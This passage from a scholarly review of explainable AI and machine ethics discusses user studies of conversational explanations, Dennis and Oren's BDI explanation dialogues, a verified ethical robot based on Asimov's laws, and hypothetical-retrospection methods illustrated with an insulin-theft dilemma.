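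Lower confidence is bad only if the system deserves trust. Winikoff treats both systems as trustworthy, and on that assumption the full explanations did harm. But the study included no system that deserved distrust, so its results cannot separate warranted trust from a general inclination to believe. Self-reported understanding also improved little, and it was higher with contrastive explanations than with full ones in only one of the six situations.

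### Conversations compared with reports and dashboards

Two larger experiments compared conversational explanations with static or less conversational ones. Both used explanations of machine-learning models' predictions, so they tested the conversational format but not explanations drawn from a BDI agent's recorded reasoning.

Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems*, recruited 200 lay users and tested their understanding objectively. The model predicted people's incomes as one of two categories. The experiment had three phases:

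1. Participants made predictions for ten people using only their own intuition.
2. They worked through ten more cases. In each they guessed first, then saw the model's prediction and explanations, and then predicted the result for a slightly altered case.
3. They returned to the original ten people and predicted what the model would say, without help.

One group received every available explanation at once in a report, while the other clicked on questions from a fixed list and read the answers in a chat window. The chat group was then significantly better at predicting the model (p < 0.004). This is the best evidence here that letting people choose their questions improves understanding, and the menus resemble those in the Covid study. However, participants learned a model's general behaviour over many cases, whereas Dennis and Oren's dialogue explains one surprising action. In a comparable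 test for the rover, people would go through a few dialogues and then predict where it will stop next.

For the master's thesis *Interactive Model Explanations for Greater Intelligibility* (Delft University of Technology, 2023), Aishwarya ran an experiment in which 245 people made decisions about loan applicants with advice from an AI system. Some had no explanations, some had a dashboard showing several kinds of explanation, and others could get explanations through a rule-based conversation. The conversation and the dashboard did not differ significantly in their effects on understanding, trust or reliance. The thesis measured understanding of the explanations on rating scales, while Mindlin and colleagues used a prediction test, which may partly explain why their results differ.

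The thesis's findings on trust matter more. People given either kind of explanation trusted the system more and followed its advice more, but they also over-relied on it, following advice they should have rejected. This is direct evidence that explanations, including conversational ones, can raise trust without making it warranted. A BDI agent's explanations could have the same effect. An accurate account of why the agent chose a plan might persuade a user who should be checking whether the agent's beliefs were true.

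### What nuclear staff and inspectors need

All these studies began with explanations that researchers had already designed. For *Should AI Systems in Nuclear Facilities Explain Decisions the Way Humans Do?* (2022), Hazel Taylor, Dennis and colleagues instead began with the people who would receive the explanations, interviewing them about robots in the nuclear sector. According to Luckcuck and colleagues, the researchers presented 16 people with scenarios, asked what information they would want, and compared the answers with how people explain things to each other. Such interviews reveal needs that a designer might miss, but Winikoff's results show that what people ask for does not always help them.

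In their 2025 work, Taylor, Dennis and colleagues turn such needs into explainability requirements, which specify what a system must explain and how. Their case study involved nuclear robots that navigate and schedule tasks. They examined whether established techniques for gathering software requirements also work for explanations, sorted the resulting requirements into categories, and wrote guidance for other safety-critical fields. A second 2025 paper, *Explainability Pattern Specifications for Human-Robot Teamwork*, by Taylor, Mavridou, Farrell and Dennis, covers patterns, which in requirements engineering are reusable templates that save engineers from writing each requirement from scratch.

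Written requirements are useful because different people need different things from the same robot. Luckcuck and colleagues argue that an operator in an emergency may need a shorter answer than usual, since reading a detailed one could delay a decision. A twelve-move dialogue like the rover's would be too long. An inspector has more time but may want to ask about something that has not happened, such as why a rover can't go to a certain waypoint in a nuclear waste store. Dennis and Oren's dialogue cannot answer this question because it compares traces of past events.

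Luckcuck and colleagues propose an architecture in which an explainer would have the BDI agent evaluate the instruction without carrying it out. If the waypoint were too close to a storage drum, the relevant plan would fail and the explainer would report the reason. The inspector could then check a safety rule before the robot entered the store. They had not yet built this architecture, and the agent would probably need changes so that the explainer could trigger its reasoning on demand.

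## What the dialogue can and cannot do for machine ethics

Machine ethics is the study of how to build machines that take ethical considerations into account when they make decisions. One way is to train a system on examples of human judgement until its decisions look acceptable. Such a system may behave well without containing any rules an inspector could read. Dennis prefers to write the ethical considerations as explicit rules, which people can examine and a program can check.

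In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) argue that complex ethical reasoning must handle several objectives, be proactive and be open to scrutiny. In many cases it must also run in real time and be verifiable. They propose a separate ethical arbiter, written as logical rules, that draws on evidence from several other reasoning components.

Explanation matters here because someone has to approve the rules. In a November 2020 conversation, reported in *AI3SD Interview with Dr Louise Dennis* (Pauli, 2021), Dennis said that people need a way to see what ethics a system contains and to sign it off. Depending on the system, a government, a user group or someone at home could do this. Dennis also saw a practical difficulty, since nobody wants to answer a 40-page questionnaire before getting into a car. She considered some choices political, such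 as how much a society will pay for high standards of assurance.

### A robot that intervenes

A robot built on these principles appears in a 2019 article by Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*. It has an ethical layer that checks each task before the robot starts to move. In the experiments, a second robot played the part of a human who did not know which objects in a small arena were dangerous. The ethical layer works in four steps:

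1. The robot's ordinary controller proposes tasks, in this case walking to object A or object B.
2. A simulator predicts how close each task would leave the robot and the human to danger. It assumes that the human is walking in a straight line towards an object.
3. If every task would leave the human too close to danger, a planner adds three points where the robot could step into the human's path.
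4. A BDI agent compares all the tasks and selects the best one.

For the comparison, Bremner and colleagues used Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put human safety first, obedience second and the robot's own safety third. They chose these laws because they are simple and well known, but say the laws are not a viable code of ethics. The agent compares tasks on human safety and considers the next law only if the tasks are equally acceptable on the first. An earlier version had combined everything into a single score, which was efficient to compute but hard for people to understand and verify.

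In one trial, the human walked towards the dangerous object A. Three of the robot's five options would have let the human get too close. From the other two, the robot chose the interception point that was safer for itself. It walked there, the human stopped, and the robot carried on to its own destination. In another trial, the human ordered the robot to go to the dangerous object and it obeyed, although it had gone to the safe one when given no order.

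A recorder stores the positions, the options with their scores, the agent's beliefs, the rule it applied and the result of each comparison. Unlike a SimpleBDI trace, this record includes the options the agent rejected. An investigator could use it to answer a contrastive question, such as why the robot chose one interception point rather than another. Bremner and colleagues reconstructed the robot's decisions from these logs themselves and report no test of whether other people could follow them. The logged scores also depend on the simulator. In some trials the simulator estimated walking times incorrectly, and the robot reached the human from the side instead of waiting in the path.

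### Verification, explanation and justification

Verification establishes whether an agent follows its ethical rules, and an explanation gives the reasons for what it did on one occasion. Neither shows that the rules are good. That requires justification, an argument for the rules themselves.

Bremner and colleagues used a model checker to verify their robot. This program explores every combination of inputs the decision module could receive. With two tasks to compare, it confirmed each of the three laws in under a minute. With three tasks, there were so many combinations that they stopped the check after a week. They then added the assumption that if task 1 beats task 2 and task 2 beats task 3, task 1 also beats task 3. This reduced the search to about 1.7 million states, and checking each law took between 64 and 77 hours. Bremner and colleagues consider three tasks enough because the planner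 adds three, but in the trials the agent compared five. The result probably carries over to five, since the rules always compare tasks in pairs, but the model checker did not establish this.

Without the assumption about consistency, the model checker found cases in which the agent selected no task because the comparisons were circular and no option was best. Informal proofs suggest that real distances and times would not produce circular comparisons.

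Even a complete verification covers only the choices the agent makes given its information, so it cannot show that the human really was walking towards object A. As Dennis told Pauli, verification always relies on a simplified description of the world, so "even if you've done a verification, it still could be wrong".

It also cannot show that Asimov's laws are right. If the rules had put obedience above human safety, the model checker could also have verified an agent that followed them. Bremner and colleagues accept this limit, claiming only that the robot's reasoning takes ethics into account, not that the robot can justify its ethical choices.

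The dialogue has the same limit, as this invented example shows. A robot is inspecting barrels in a nuclear waste store when a person walks towards a leak. The guards hold for two plans, one to inspect the next barrel (priority 2) and one to warn a person in danger (priority 3). At time 15 the robot sounds a warning. Its supervisor, who had expected it to inspect the barrel, asks why. The robot answers that it selected the warning plan at time 14. When the supervisor asks why it selected that plan, the robot cites its belief that a person was near a leak. The supervisor questions that belief too, and the robot cites the percept that added it at time 12.

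Suppose the supervisor accepts that someone was there but still thinks the inspection should have come first. In a second dialogue, the supervisor responds to the warning plan by asserting that the robot selected the inspection plan instead. The robot replies that the warning plan takes precedence, which ends the dialogue. The supervisor has learned how the robot ranks the two plans, but Dennis and Oren provide no move for asking whether a warning should outrank an inspection.

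If the programmer had reversed the priorities, the robot would have carried on inspecting while the person walked into the leak, and its explanation would have been just as accurate and complete.

The programmer could put the ranking into the guards instead, so that the robot may inspect barrels only when nobody is in danger. The supervisor could then find out which belief had ruled out the inspection, but the programmer would still have chosen the requirement. The dialogue can show that choice to someone who may object to it. This fits Dennis's view that people should see and approve a system's ethics, although they would have to argue about the ranking outside the dialogue.

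### Judging a decision from its possible outcomes

Dennis later worked with Simon Kolker, Ramon Fraga Pereira and Mengwei Xu on a method that reaches decisions by comparing arguments. Their paper, *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker et al., 2023), adapts a procedure by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. The decision-maker imagines each way an action could turn out and considers, looking back from that outcome, whether choosing the action was defensible.

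Hansson's example is a choice between an apple and a coin toss that could win a holiday in Hawaii. Someone who loses the toss gets nothing, but can say the chance was worth taking. Someone who takes the apple has no such defence for passing up that chance, so the procedure recommends the toss. Kolker and colleagues use the term "negative retrospection" for discovering that a decision was flawed given what was known at the time. They avoid the word "regret" because people often regret things they could not have foreseen.

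Their program creates an argument for every possible outcome of every action, each claiming that the action was acceptable. An argument for a rival action attacks it if two conditions hold under some moral theory:

1. This outcome violated the theory and the rival's outcome did not.
2. This action was more likely to violate the theory than the rival action was.

The second condition prevents the program from condemning a reasonable decision that had an unlucky result.

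Kolker and colleagues tested the program on a university library system that could recommend a book to a student the night before an exam, but only by using other students' borrowing records. The recommendation raises the student's chance of passing from 0.3 to 0.54, so the program recommends the book if passing is all that counts. When a rule against misusing data is added, every outcome of recommending the book comes under attack. Not recommending it comes under attack only if the student fails, which has a probability of 0.7, so the program withholds the recommendation.

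Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, extend the method from single actions to policies, which specify what to do at each step as events unfold. They test it on an established ethical dilemma in which Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and will probably die without it. His neighbour Carla has some, but he does not have permission to take it.

In the simplest version, Hal has a 0.6 chance of dying in each of the two hours before his next delivery, so he has a 0.16 chance of surviving if he waits. If he steals the insulin, there is a 0.6 chance that both live, a 0.15 chance that only Hal dies, a 0.15 chance that only Carla dies and a 0.1 chance that both die. If each death counts as −10, the expected value is −5 for stealing and −8.4 for waiting.

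Suppose that Hal steals the insulin and Carla dies. Waiting might have turned out better, so the first condition holds. But waiting had the lower expected value, so the second condition fails. The theft is therefore not wrong under a theory that counts both lives equally, though it is wrong under an absolute rule against stealing, however things turn out.

The program gives each policy π a score for non-acceptability and chooses the policy with the lowest:

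N(π) = Σ P(h) × (number of attacks on h)

Here h is one possible course of events under the policy, and P(h) is its probability. A score of zero means that no outcome would give grounds for negative retrospection.

A larger version of the case has ten-minute steps, a risk that Hal is caught and an option to leave money for Carla. The program's choice depended on how the researchers ranked the moral theories:

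| Theories and ranking | Chosen policy | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's welfare and Carla's welfare equal | Steal | 0.109 |
| Carla's welfare first | Wait | 0 |
| Hal's welfare first | Steal | 0 |
| Both equal, with an equally ranked rule against stealing | Steal | 0.237 |
| Hal's welfare and a rule allowing theft with compensation, both above Carla's welfare | Steal and leave the larger sum | 0.147 |

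Each attack specifies an outcome, a moral theory and the probabilities involved, so a user could dispute the 0.6 chance of death or the value placed on Carla's life. Kolker and colleagues sketched such an exchange in 2023, in which one person objects that another action would not have broken a principle, and the other person replies that it would have been more likely to break a different one. They have not built such a dialogue or tested the arguments on users, and in 2025 they claimed only that the approach has potential for explainability.

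The score of 0.109 in the first result must come from objections about the risk to Carla, because ranking Hal's welfare first lowers it to zero without changing Hal's prospects. Kolker and colleagues think the score probably reflects outcomes in which Hal steals the insulin and dies anyway. Their misreading suggests that users would also need help interpreting such scores. A dialogue that let users ask which theory lay behind an attack would show them where the objections came from.

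It would leave some choices unexplained. Kolker and colleagues leave the selection and ranking of theories to stakeholders, such as owners, regulators and the people affected. Someone who asked why Hal's welfare came before Carla's would learn only that the stakeholders had ranked it that way. That is still more useful than a bare plan priority, because people can debate a ranking of moral theories without reading the program. The method is also practical only for small problems, since the number of possible histories can grow exponentially.

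### What explanation contributes to responsibility

A grant called Computational Agent Responsibility funded both the Covid advice study and the 2023 work on hypothetical retrospection. Dennis co-wrote two papers that year on forward-looking responsibility in agent systems and another on the explanations that interest lawyers. Dennis and her colleagues therefore study explanation and responsibility together, but these links do not show that the dialogue can determine who is responsible for a decision.

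The dialogue could help investigators narrow down where to look. If it ends at a percept, they can check the sensor and the conditions at the time. If it ends at a priority, they can ask who set and approved that priority. But a trace doesn't record who wrote a plan, who maintained a sensor or what either of them should have known, all of which people need to know to assign blame.

Dennis also served on the working group for IEEE P7001, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, and co-wrote a 2021 paper about the proposed standard. Bremner and colleagues cite the proposed standard as a sign that the demand for transparent robots is becoming mainstream. Dennis's work on the standard is not evidence that the dialogue meets it.

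### Systems without explicit plans and beliefs

The main objection to relying on this method is that it needs explicit plans and beliefs, which neural networks, including language models, do not provide. Dennis remarked to Pauli that most people now mean machine learning when they say AI. In 2019 Bremner and colleagues called it "virtually impossible" to extract humanlike explanations from neural networks.

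Dennis writes on her university page that her background is not in neural networks, deep learning or large language models, and that she is not qualified to supervise students specialising in them. Her judgement of what explicit programs can offer therefore deserves more weight than her judgement of the limits of learned systems.

One proposed reply is to extract explicit rules from a learned model and let people question those. But the rules might only approximate the model, in which case the dialogue would give reasons for decisions that the model had reached in some other way. GenEth, a system by Michael and Susan Anderson, avoids this problem by learning explicit rules from the start. It generalises from ethicists' judgements to a principle that people can read, and the robot uses that principle to decide. Bremner and colleagues cite GenEth as evidence that a system can learn its ethics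 and still be transparent. However, GenEth does not show how to recover such a principle from a large neural network that is already trained.

A more practical reply is to combine the two kinds of system. A neural network could recognise people and hazards while a BDI agent decided what to do about them, much as the ethical layer in the 2019 robot sits on top of an ordinary controller. The agent's decisions, though not the network's, could then still be verified and questioned through dialogue. If the network mistook a shadow for a person near a leak, the supervisor could trace the agent's decision back to a percept but could not learn from the dialogue why the network produced it.
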